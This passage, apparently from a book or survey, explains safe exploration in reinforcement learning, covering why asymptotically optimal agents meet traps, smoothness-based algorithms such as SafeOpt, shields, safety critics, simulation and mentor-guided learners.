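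A learner that explores at random can get round this. Its chance of exploring can approach zero while it still explores infinitely often, as with the learner that explored with probability 1/t. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this idea in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to design an agent called Inq. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it considers plans of every length. They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time.

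### Why the curious agent comes to harm

The same three researchers then studied such agents in dangerous places. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under an assumption they call No Heaven, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, make any event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible.

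No Heaven means that in the agent's actual environment, no course of action leads to a value approaching 1, the maximum. The agent may get the maximum reward, even infinitely often, but it can't reach a state where its reward stays near the maximum forever.

An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation recurs forever, and a fixed plan started from that situation would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that after a certain time the agent has no real opportunity to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated".

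Suppose a robot passes the same button on a wall every day. Pressing the button normally does nothing, but each press has a one in a thousand chance of blowing up the robot. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the robot presses the button seven times and never again, although it keeps passing it.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the eighth press, which brings the maximum reward forever. If a program can simulate the real world, it can simulate this one too.
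3. The robot never makes an eighth press, so everything it experiences is the same in both worlds.
4. In the second world, it could have a value of 1 every time it passes the button. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1, so the gap never closes.
5. The robot is therefore not strongly optimal in the second world. But a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to be optimal in every computable world, so it can't stop after seven presses.

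The same argument works for any other number, so the robot must keep pressing forever. It may press less and less often, but its chance of surviving n presses is 0.999^n, which is about 37 per cent after 1,000 presses and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. For plans that take several steps, the proof starts with one step and adds the others one at a time.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for weakly optimal agents, which requires the situation to come up in more than a vanishing fraction of steps. The 2016 thesis had already argued informally that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, since any of them might hide treasure. The newer theorem makes this claim exact and extends it to any event.

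As long as the robot's guarantee covers every computable world, it has to keep checking for the second world, even if it thinks that world is unlikely and has seen a hundred other robots blow up at the same button. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out all his life, but asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump.

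They also tested approximate versions of Inq and two weakly optimal agents on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a one in five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. In 20 simulated runs, these agents explored until they fell into traps, even though their starting beliefs allowed for a trap in any square. An agent named Mentee, which lets a mentor explore for it, did better. The grid was small and unusually dangerous, and the agents planned only six steps ahead, so the test is weak evidence of how soon a similar agent would come to harm elsewhere.

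### Giving up the guarantee

An agent can avoid this by deciding that some possibilities aren't worth checking. The theoretical agent AIXI considers all computable environments, gives each a starting probability, called a prior, and takes whatever action has the highest expected value. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a simplified version. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before. Trying the second action immediately has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries at step 100 and gets 0, the probability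 that the action never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent never does.

If the action would have started giving reward at step 200, the agent misses half the available reward for the rest of its life. The loss is real but bounded, and giving up seems sensible where another try might be fatal.

An agent like this depends heavily on its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes "dogmatic" priors that can stop an agent from taking a single exploratory action. If the agent is nearly certain that any departure from its routine leads to hell, it will follow a mediocre routine forever and never find out that it was wrong. If the prior instead makes the agent too willing to try new things, exploration can kill it.

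### How much depends on the premises

Optimality in every computable environment is an extreme demand. Few people need a robot that would discover a reward that appears only on the eighth press of a dangerous button. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no ordinary program with fixed rules can meet even the weak version of the demand. Given such a program, someone can write an environment that predicts its every action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The theorem is therefore best read as an argument against setting this goal, and it doesn't show that every capable learner will destroy itself. The two-door proof is harder to dismiss because it needs only two ordinary worlds.

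The theorem also sets no time limit. Asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps, so the robot could leave the button alone for a billion years and still satisfy the definition. A machine that runs for ten years may never come to harm in this way, but the guarantee of optimality is then no use to its owner, because it may take effect only after the machine has stopped running.

If the owner wants results within the machine's lifetime, the problem returns in a finite form. Suppose the robot should have at least a 90 per cent chance of finding a reward hidden behind the hundredth press. Its chance of surviving 100 presses is only about 90.5 per cent, so it must be almost certain to keep pressing until it either reaches the hundredth press or blows up. Its risk of death is then more than 9 per cent. It runs this risk in the real world too, where the hundredth press does nothing,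 because it can't tell the two worlds apart before making that press.

"Incapacitated" is a questionable word for the theorem's other outcome. Cohen and colleagues defend it by saying that a person or an autopilot that couldn't destroy itself would have lost much of its normal ability. That is true of a robot with no arms, but an agent could also keep adding backup copies of itself in distant places. Eventually, no fixed plan could destroy all the copies within a fixed number of steps, so the agent's destruction would count as inaccessible even though it had lost no abilities. Most people would call that agent secure. Both cases count as the same outcome in the theorem, so a safe outcome remains possible, at least in theory.

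### Ashby's machine and the curious agent

The No Heaven assumption matters most for the comparison with Ashby. Suppose the homeostat gets a reward of 1 whenever all its magnets are within bounds and 0 otherwise. Once it finds a stable setting, it gets the maximum reward forever unless someone disturbs it. This is heaven in the theorem's sense, and exploring further cannot increase the reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that an agent that recognised such a state could stop exploring, but they say the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far would keep exploring anyway.

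The homeostat doesn't search for the special state, and it may never reach it if its first stable setting keeps the magnets near the centre. If a strongly optimal agent controlled the same magnets and its reward could always be a little higher, it would have to keep returning to every state it could reach, including the special state.

A warning could save Ashby's homeostat but not the curious agent. The homeostat dies because it lacks information, so it could avoid the spring if it had a sensor for the relay and a rule for acting on it. The curious agent would still have to go to 30 degrees sooner or later, even if it had the wiring diagram and the wreck of an identical machine to examine, because no amount of information is enough to end its exploration.

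### Knowledge from outside

A learner at the two doors does better if it already knows something about doors, but small risks still add up over repeated choices. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 independent choices, it needs about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving each one.

The learner can't get this knowledge by opening the doors. Kosoy concludes that the problem "clearly cannot be overcome without using prior knowledge about the environment", and adds that for any task people can already do, somebody has the knowledge. Getting it into the algorithm is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. The motmots' aversion to red and yellow rings is knowledge of this kind, acquired through the deaths of birds in earlier generations.

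Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the Heaven or Hell problem into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the learner prior knowledge, and letting it get outside help. Their own learner can ask a mentor and assumes that similar states call for similar actions, so it doesn't have to find out for itself which door is fatal. They don't claim to have refuted the two-door argument.

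Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By the time the child leaves home, it should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

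## Safe exploration from smoothness, models and practice in simulation

Researchers who design safe learners supply the knowledge that was missing at the two doors in different ways. Some assume that safety changes gradually from one action to the next. Others give the learner beliefs about which places it can leave again, a model that predicts what an action will do, or a record of earlier failures. Many let it fail in a simulator first. Each method can replace a fatal trial while its assumptions hold, but the methods fail in different ways when the environment contains something like Ashby's relay and spring.

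### Moving only as far as the slope allows

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best of many possible actions while trying only those whose value stays above a safety threshold. The actions might be settings for an electrode that stimulates an injured spinal cord, where a bad setting causes pain. Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without assumptions. Their two main ones are that the learner starts with at least one action known to be safe and that the value changes by only a limited amount between similar actions.

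Mathematicians call the limit on that rate of change a Lipschitz constant, L. If the value at one point is at least ℓ, then at a distance d it can't be lower than ℓ − Ld. With a safety threshold of h, the learner can therefore move any distance up to

d = (ℓ − h)/L.

Suppose the learner measures a safety of 1, the threshold is 0 and L is 2. It may then move a distance of up to 0.5. If there is a cliff at a distance of 0.3, where safety drops at once from 0.9 to far below zero, the learner can go over it. Its measurement was accurate and it followed the rule, but the rule is valid only if there are no cliffs.

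When the assumption is true, the learner slows down as it nears danger. Suppose safety really falls by 1 per unit of distance, so that it runs out at a distance of 1. The learner moves 0.5 and measures a safety of 0.5, which allows it to move another 0.25, and then 0.125. Each move covers half the remaining distance, so after five moves the learner is at 0.97 and still safe. As with the kitten and the fire, the warning comes from a quantity that changes continuously.

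Real measurements contain noise, so SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every action an estimated value and a margin of error. The margin is narrow near actions the learner has tried and wide far from them. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the estimates and margins with the latest measurement.
2. It certifies an action as safe if the bottom of the margin at a certified neighbour is high enough to rule out a fall below the threshold.
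3. Among the certified actions, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might allow it to certify more.
4. From these, it tries the action with the widest margin of error, because that trial should teach it most.

Sui and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions hold, then with at least a chosen probability SafeOpt gets close to the best action it can reach safely and never tries an unsafe one. It may never find the best action overall. If an unsafe stretch separates that action from the starting point, no measurement on the near side can show that the action is safe.

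Tests of SafeOpt used recorded film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt very rarely chose an option below the safety threshold, while a standard method with no safety rule soon did. Because the outcomes were already recorded, bad choices caused no harm. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a four-rotor aircraft, starting from settings known to be safe.

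A designer can allow for steeper drops in safety by raising L, the assumed maximum rate at which safety changes with distance, but the learner then needs more measurements. If safety might fall by 1 within a distance of 0.01, L has to be 100, and a learner that measures a safety of 1 can move only 0.01 at a time. It needs about 100 measurements to cross a line of length 1, about 10,000 to cover a square with sides of that length, and about a trillion if it has six settings to adjust. If safety changes discontinuously, no finite L is high enough.

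Changes that are nearly as abrupt occur in ordinary control problems. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose distance from equilibrium is multiplied by a number a at every step. If a is 0.9999, a disturbance shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size in 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows about 22,000 times larger. A learner that measured only the final distance would find an abrupt jump between the two settings. But the rate of recovery, 1 − a, falls smoothly through zero as a increases, so a learner that measured it would get a warning. Measuring a better quantity can sometimes remove a discontinuity. It wouldn't help with Ashby's special state, because nothing about the magnets changes as they approach it.

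### Smoothness for a learner that has to travel

SafeOpt can try any certified action next, but a robot has to travel from one place to another. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended the idea to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The robot visits a place only if nearby measurements certify it as safe and the robot can get there and back through other certified places. They assume that the robot knows where each move would take it and has to learn only which moves are safe.

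They tested SafeMDP on a digital map of Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover failed if it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees, so they set the limit at 25. SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area within 525 measurements and never attempted an unsafe move. A version that didn't check for a safe way back soon got stuck. A version that ignored the slopes eventually attempted an unsafe climb, as did a rover that moved at random.

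The experiment used a single map, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the statistical model to make the rover both safe and willing to explore. A rover on unknown ground couldn't tune its model by trial and error in the same way. They also say that safety is impossible to ensure without prior knowledge, and give a discontinuous safety measure as an example.

### When the smoothness bound is wrong

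SafeOpt can also fail on a perfectly smooth problem if its margins of error are too narrow. In theory, their width depends partly on an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how sharply the function varies overall. Margins calculated this way are often so wide that the learner can hardly explore, so programmers replaced the formula with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of had taken a shortcut like this, which removes the safety guarantee.

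To see whether this mattered in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one smooth function with the constant set to 2. The slope limit was correct, and every run began at a safe point. The algorithm still tried at least one unsafe action in 2,862 runs, though that exact figure applies only to this function. In a related test on 100 functions, the margins failed to contain the true function 27 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied enormously between functions.

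The formula doesn't help if the norm is unknown, and engineers rarely have any way to know it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms of this type can't currently be made reliably safe in practice if their safety depends on a limit on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues' alternative uses only limits on the slope and the measurement error. In the earlier example, if a measurement of 1 might be wrong by up to 0.2, the learner can move (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

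This is an improvement, because an engineer may know how fast a physical quantity can change. But someone has to know that slope limit beforehand. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a learner can't safely estimate it from its own measurements, because those measurements would already have to be safe.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far and uses a value near the largest of their norms as its estimate. The estimate was too low only twice in a test on 200 artificial functions. On a test function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt was too cautious to find the best action when given a norm of 25, and tried unsafe actions when given a norm of 1. Their algorithm found the best action safely.

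The estimate is reliable only if the true function resembles the random ones, an assumption about nature that Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge. Smooth random curves contain no abrupt changes. If all the measurements so far come from the safe side of a discontinuity, the estimated norm can look reasonable until the system reaches it.

Some learners don't need this much caution. Fiedler and colleagues note that when a crash only spoils an experiment, an algorithm that accepts a few crashes can explore more boldly and may find a better result. A robot that lands on a mat can try something else, as the pike could after hitting the glass, but the designer has to know which crashes the robot will survive.

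### Keeping a way back

People learning a dangerous skill often stay where they can undo a mistake. A beginner flying a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely with the power off, and a skier avoids a valley that has no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) turned this habit into a rule in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. If the learner is recalled at any moment, it must be able to return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. Wrecked and stranded helicopters both count as failures under this rule because neither can return.

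The learner works out this probability from its beliefs about what its actions do. Suppose the return route from some place is either up or left, with equal probability, and the wrong choice is final. The learner can be sure that a route exists, but its chance of returning is only one half because it doesn't know which one to take. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that is good enough across all the possibilities.

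A list of safe places or actions isn't enough either, because the danger can depend on how often the learner repeats an action. An action with a 1 per cent chance of stranding the learner may be worth taking once, but after 500 repetitions the learner has less than a 1 per cent chance of still being free.

Checking exactly whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replaced their condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. In one of their examples, a robot moves over squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can drop any distance but climb only one level, and it can see the heights of neighbouring squares. A move east would block its return if an unseen square had one particular height of the five, so its chance of getting back is 0.8. The robot stays where it is if it must be certain of returning, but moves east if the required probability is low enough.

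They also simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a map covering 2 km by 1 km of Mars. They measured its learning by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned least because it soon entered a crater and couldn't get out. Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. Standard exploration methods assume that the learner can get out of any situation, and on this terrain the assumption made them less efficient as well as less safe. The result comes from one area, and the cautious rovers' advantage would disappear on flat ground.

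Turchetta and colleagues point out that the required probability applies to each step of the exploration separately, since the learner makes a new plan after every move. Small risks of being stranded can therefore add up over a long trip.

The rover's safety depends on the beliefs it starts with. Suppose some firm-looking ground is a thin crust over deep sand. If the rover's beliefs give this no probability, it calculates that it is certain to return and drives onto the crust. If they give each unfamiliar patch a 5 per cent chance of being a crust, a rover that requires a 98 per cent chance of return will stay off until it gets better information. It can get that information from a distance only if it believes that similar-looking places behave alike. Moldovan and Abbeel consider the ability to learn about a place before going there critical for safety.

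### Vetoing an action before the learner takes it

A designer who has a model of the environment can add a separate program, called a shield, that checks each action the learner proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. The learner can still explore the remaining actions.

A cart rolling towards the edge of a table shows how a shield works. At each step, the learner can raise the cart's speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and the cart then moves a number of units equal to its new speed. If the learner brakes at every step from speed v, the cart travels another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 units before it stops. That is 6 units from speed 4 and 10 from speed 5.

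Suppose the cart is 10 units from the edge and moving at speed 4.

| Proposed speed | Distance left after the move | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Blocks |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Allows |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Allows |

The shield blocks the first action while the cart is still well away from the edge. An error-controlled regulator would do nothing at that point because there is no error to correct yet. The distance left minus the distance needed to stop is an example of a barrier function. As long as it doesn't fall below zero, the cart can stop in time.

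When no simple formula exists, a computer can work backwards. It marks every lethal state, then every state in which every action might lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. If the starting state isn't marked, the shield will always allow at least one action.

Given the relay's wiring diagram, a shield could keep the homeostat's magnets away from the special state from the first trial. However, the guarantee covers only dangers in the model. If the real edge of the table is 2 units closer than in the model, the shield lets the cart keep its speed of 4 and then brake, which takes 10 units when only 8 are available.

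Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) object in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of shield needs a model of the whole environment, which designers often don't have. Their own method starts with a partial model and improves it. The agent can see which states within two steps are lethal, but it doesn't know how reliably its actions lead to the intended states. One part of the program learns which actions bring reward. Another records how often each action has led to each state, estimates the risk of entering a lethal state within two steps, and vetoes actions whose risk might be too high.

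The veto also takes into account uncertainty about the risk. The program adds √(C/(1 − C)) standard deviations to its average estimate to get an upper limit on the true risk with confidence C. If the average is 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 2 per cent and C is 0.8, it adds two standard deviations and treats the risk as 5 per cent. The program lowers C as the agent visits a state more often. If it would have to veto every action, it allows the one with the lowest average risk.

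They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent had to cross a slippery bridge. The agent could move in one of four directions or stay put, but 4 per cent of the time it slipped and did one of the other four actions instead, so each wrong action had a probability of 1 per cent. The agents began with different beliefs about that probability, and the results below are averages over ten agents.

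| Initial belief about each wrong outcome | Highest accepted risk | Episodes | Failures | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no information) | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 11% |
| 20% (no information) | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 28% |
| 6.25% (too pessimistic) | 33% | 500 | 32.1 | 6% |
| 6.25% (too pessimistic) | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 1% (correct) | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 3% |
| 1% (correct) | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
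| No risk model | None | 1,500 | 990.5 | 66% |

With the accepted risk set at 1 per cent, the agent with correct beliefs failed far more often than the pessimistic one. It correctly judged that walking next to a lethal square carried an acceptable risk at each step, but over hundreds of episodes it sometimes slipped. The pessimistic agent overestimated the risk and stayed a square further away, which kept it safer. When Mitta and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.33 per cent, the agent with correct beliefs failed only 1.1 times on average, still more than the pessimistic agent's 0.5 under the 1 per cent limit.

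The agent with no information did worse under the stricter limit than under the looser one. When it first saw a lethal square, every action looked too risky, so it chose one at random. If that action turned out harmless, it looked safer than the untried ones, and the agent kept choosing it. In one run, the agent happened to stay put on a square within sight of the danger. It then made the same choice every time it was on that square, so it left only when it slipped.

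Pessimism didn't always work either. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the pessimistic agent with the 1 per cent limit crossed the bridge only about 18 times in 500 episodes and failed about 14 times. In a version of the video game Pac-Man with ten times as many states, an agent using the method failed in about a quarter of its episodes, while an ordinary learner failed in all 1,500. Each result came from a single run.

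The agent on the bridge had the advantage of always seeing lethal squares from two steps away. A lethal square that looked like any other would have added nothing to its estimate of the risk. The agents also restarted after each failure with their counts intact, so an agent that died 14 times could learn from the first 13 deaths.

### Learning danger from failures

If nobody can supply a model or point out the dangers, a learner can try to estimate danger from experience. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave a learner only one safety signal, which is 1 when the learner fails catastrophically and 0 otherwise. The learner uses this signal to train a second neural network, the safety critic, to estimate how likely each action is to end in failure.

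When the learner proposes an action, the critic estimates its danger. If the estimate is above a limit, the learner draws another action, up to 100 times. If none is below the limit, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

The critic is trained to overestimate danger. Training raises its estimates for actions the learner would choose now and lowers them for actions already in the learner's records. The critic therefore rates unfamiliar actions as more dangerous than the data alone would justify, which makes the learner wary of them, somewhat as brown rats are wary of new objects.

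Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, after each update, the probability of failure in an episode is very likely to be no higher than

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the failure probability the designer allows, and ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate from a limited sample. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger. The last term accounts for the change in behaviour at each update. It contains δ, the limit on that change, and ε, which measures how far the new behaviour can alter the danger in any one state. The discount factor γ sets how much later events count.

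In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and δ was 0.01, which makes the last term about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, this term is 1.4, which is higher than any probability can be. The bound is therefore informative only if the critic exaggerates enough to cancel most of that term, by about 14ε on average. Much more exaggeration would leave the learner with hardly any actions below the limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

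The method was tested on five simulated tasks. A point had to get past traps in one and a car in another, a robot arm had to push a block in two more, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling in the fifth. The failure rate during training was up to 50 per cent lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods, and the learners did the tasks about as well or better. But even with the allowed failure probability set to zero, there were "quite a few failures" at first. The average rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

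Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that a learner which gets all its information from its own trials has to fail a few times early on, because otherwise the critic never sees an example of failure. They also show that, if the designer tightens the limit at the right pace, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of experience, so a hundred times as much experience raises the ceiling on failures only tenfold. This bound is useful for a simulated robot that can start again, but it doesn't help a real robot that breaks the first time it fails.

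The critic can't identify Ashby's special state until some episode has set off the spring. Because it overestimates danger, it may keep the learner away for a while, but every harmless visit to 29 degrees lowers its estimate of the danger there. Neural networks tend to give similar estimates to similar states, so its estimate for 30 degrees will probably fall too.

The traps in the car task were less sudden than this. The car began with 25 units of health, lost one for each step it spent in a trap, and failed only when it had none left. In the main experiments, the researchers reported only the final failure to the learner, so the gradual loss of health gave it no warning. When they also reported each lost unit, the learner could detect an approaching failure, which they describe as an easier problem.

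In another test, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the learners 1,000 recorded examples from the car task, marked according to whether the car was in a trap. Every method then failed less often, and theirs benefited most. Somebody had to know where the traps were to mark the examples, but the learners didn't have to find them all by driving into them.

### Failing where someone can reset the world

Nearly all of these failures happened in simulation, where a destroyed robot can be reset in a moment. Engineers can use this by letting a robot make its worst mistakes in a simulator and leaving it only small adjustments to learn in the real world.

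Tokmak and colleagues imitated this process on six standard problems, including a lunar lander and an eight-jointed walking machine called the ant. They first trained each learner by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no limit on failures. Then they altered the simulators to stand in for the real world, for example by adding wind to the lander's, and used their safe algorithm to adjust the trained behaviour. The algorithm improved the reward on all six problems without crossing the safety threshold. SafeOpt often crossed the threshold when they set its norm too low, in some cases crashing the lander. With a high norm, it mostly explored very little or stopped early.

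The count of zero failures covers only the second stage, since nothing restricted failures in the first. The altered simulators were also similar enough to the originals that the trained behaviour was still safe at the start. If the real world had contained a cliff in the path of that behaviour, the first real trial would have gone over it before the safe algorithm could adjust the behaviour.

Tokmak and colleagues then tested their algorithm on a real pendulum, which a motor balances by turning an arm. Starting from settings that already worked, the algorithm adjusted two of the controller's settings over 30 trials. Every trial was safe, and the balancing improved significantly. By the rule of three, 30 clean trials alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent. The theoretical guarantee was not much stronger, because with the values they chose it allowed about an 11 per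 cent chance of at least one unsafe trial. The method's success on real equipment is encouraging, but a fall doesn't usually destroy the pendulum.

Running more simulations doesn't reduce the risk from a danger that the simulator omits. If a robot completes 10,000 simulated runs without failing, the upper limit on its risk in the simulator is about 3 in 10,000. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator omits a lethal feature of the real world, and that the robot would meet that feature on half of its first real runs. The omission alone then adds a risk of 2.5 per cent, about 80 times the upper limit from simulation.

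Designers can add invented dangers to a simulator, such as a spring at a different angle in every run. A learner trained this way might find that keeping the magnets close to the centre works best. But the designers would have to think of springs first. Recorded data is limited in the same way, because a log in which nobody reached 30 degrees contains nothing about what happens there. A log of wrecks is much more useful, provided it includes what led to them.

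It is also hard to tell from the simulated tasks how well any method would cope with a lethal discontinuity. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted their car task from Ray, Achiam and Amodei's 2019 safe-exploration benchmark. A car in a trap loses health one unit at a time, a block tilts before it falls over, and the agent on the slippery bridge can see lethal squares before it reaches them. A low number of failures on these tasks is good evidence that a learner can handle gradual or visible dangers, but little evidence that it can handle a hidden spring. If a benchmark hid the boundary and ended the whole test at the first crossing, then by the two-door argument a learner's score would depend on luck, on what it knew at the start and on how little it explored.

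## Asking for help and declining to act

A learner near a hidden boundary can avoid it with help from somebody who knows where it is. Young laboratory monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching an older monkey's fright, without meeting a dangerous snake themselves. Designers can give an artificial learner a mentor, a person or program it can ask for a safe action. A learner without a mentor may still have the option of not acting when it doesn't recognise its situation.

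### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They then designed Mentee, an agent that never takes an action just to see what happens. When it explores, it lets a mentor choose the action, watches the result, and updates its beliefs about both the world and the mentor. Otherwise, it does whatever it expects to bring the most reward.

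Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. Suppose a lever pays out with some unknown probability, and the agent begins by treating every probability as equally likely. The first pull gives it about 0.28 bits of information on average. After 100 pulls, half of which paid out, the next pull gives about 0.007 bits. Mentee makes this kind of estimate for stretches of every length m, because some effects appear only after several steps. Its probability of deferring is

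β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × V(m, k)},

where the sum runs over every m and over k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor, and η sets how readily it explores. Including recent estimates makes the mentor more likely to stay in control for a whole stretch.

Cohen and colleagues proved that β goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so it can't keep deferring with more than some fixed probability, because it would then gain an infinite amount of information. Once it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict how well the mentor's behaviour would turn out, and it switches to that behaviour if its own plan looks worse.

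Because of the words "from the same position", Mentee can fall into a trap and still meet the guarantee, just as an agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself while following its own plan if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

In the grid experiment where Mentee did better than the curious agents, its mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee also earned more reward than the mentor while deferring to it on only about 7 per cent of steps. This shows that a learner can outdo a safe but aimless mentor, although few real mentors know where every trap is.

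### Acting only where the advisor might

Kosoy designed a learner that also checks its own plans against what its advisor might do. The advisor has to be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. A sane advisor can still be a poor guide. For example, an advisor that picks at random among slot machines that do no lasting harm is sane, so a learner that always delegated to it could do badly.

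The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the learner delegates the action to the advisor and watches what it does. The learner drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

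A single delegation to an advisor solves Kosoy's two-world trap problem. Action b is fatal in the first world and action a is fatal in the second, and the advisor always takes the safe action. A learner about to take a delegates instead, because the advisor would never take a in the second world. If the advisor takes a, the learner can rule out the second world and safely take a by itself from then on.

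Kosoy proved that if the learner looks H steps ahead, its average loss per step is at most proportional to H^(−1/4), and its number of delegations is very likely at most proportional to H^(1/4). Looking 10,000 times further ahead therefore raises the limit on delegations only tenfold and cuts the limit on average loss to a tenth. But both limits also grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, and they hold only if one of those hypotheses is true.

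### Surviving every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a target that covers the learner's own actions as well as its exploration. In each round, the learner receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Its payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, assuming that none has happened yet. Its chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of these payoffs, so a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds gives a survival chance of about 0.37.

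Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the learner's, and it should shrink to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per round shrink. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner makes ten mistakes in 1,000 rounds, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The average loss is only 0.001 per round, but the learner's chance of surviving all the rounds is about 35 per cent.

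The learner never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns about danger only from the mentor's answers. To use those answers in new situations, it needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If μ(x, y) is the payoff for action y on input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

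If L = 0.1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's answer for one input on the other changes the chance of survival by at most 0.001.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help shrinks to zero, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor.

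The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose this range has 10,000 equal sections and L is 1. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the rest. If the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it never asks about at least nine-tenths of the sections and has to guess there. It then makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

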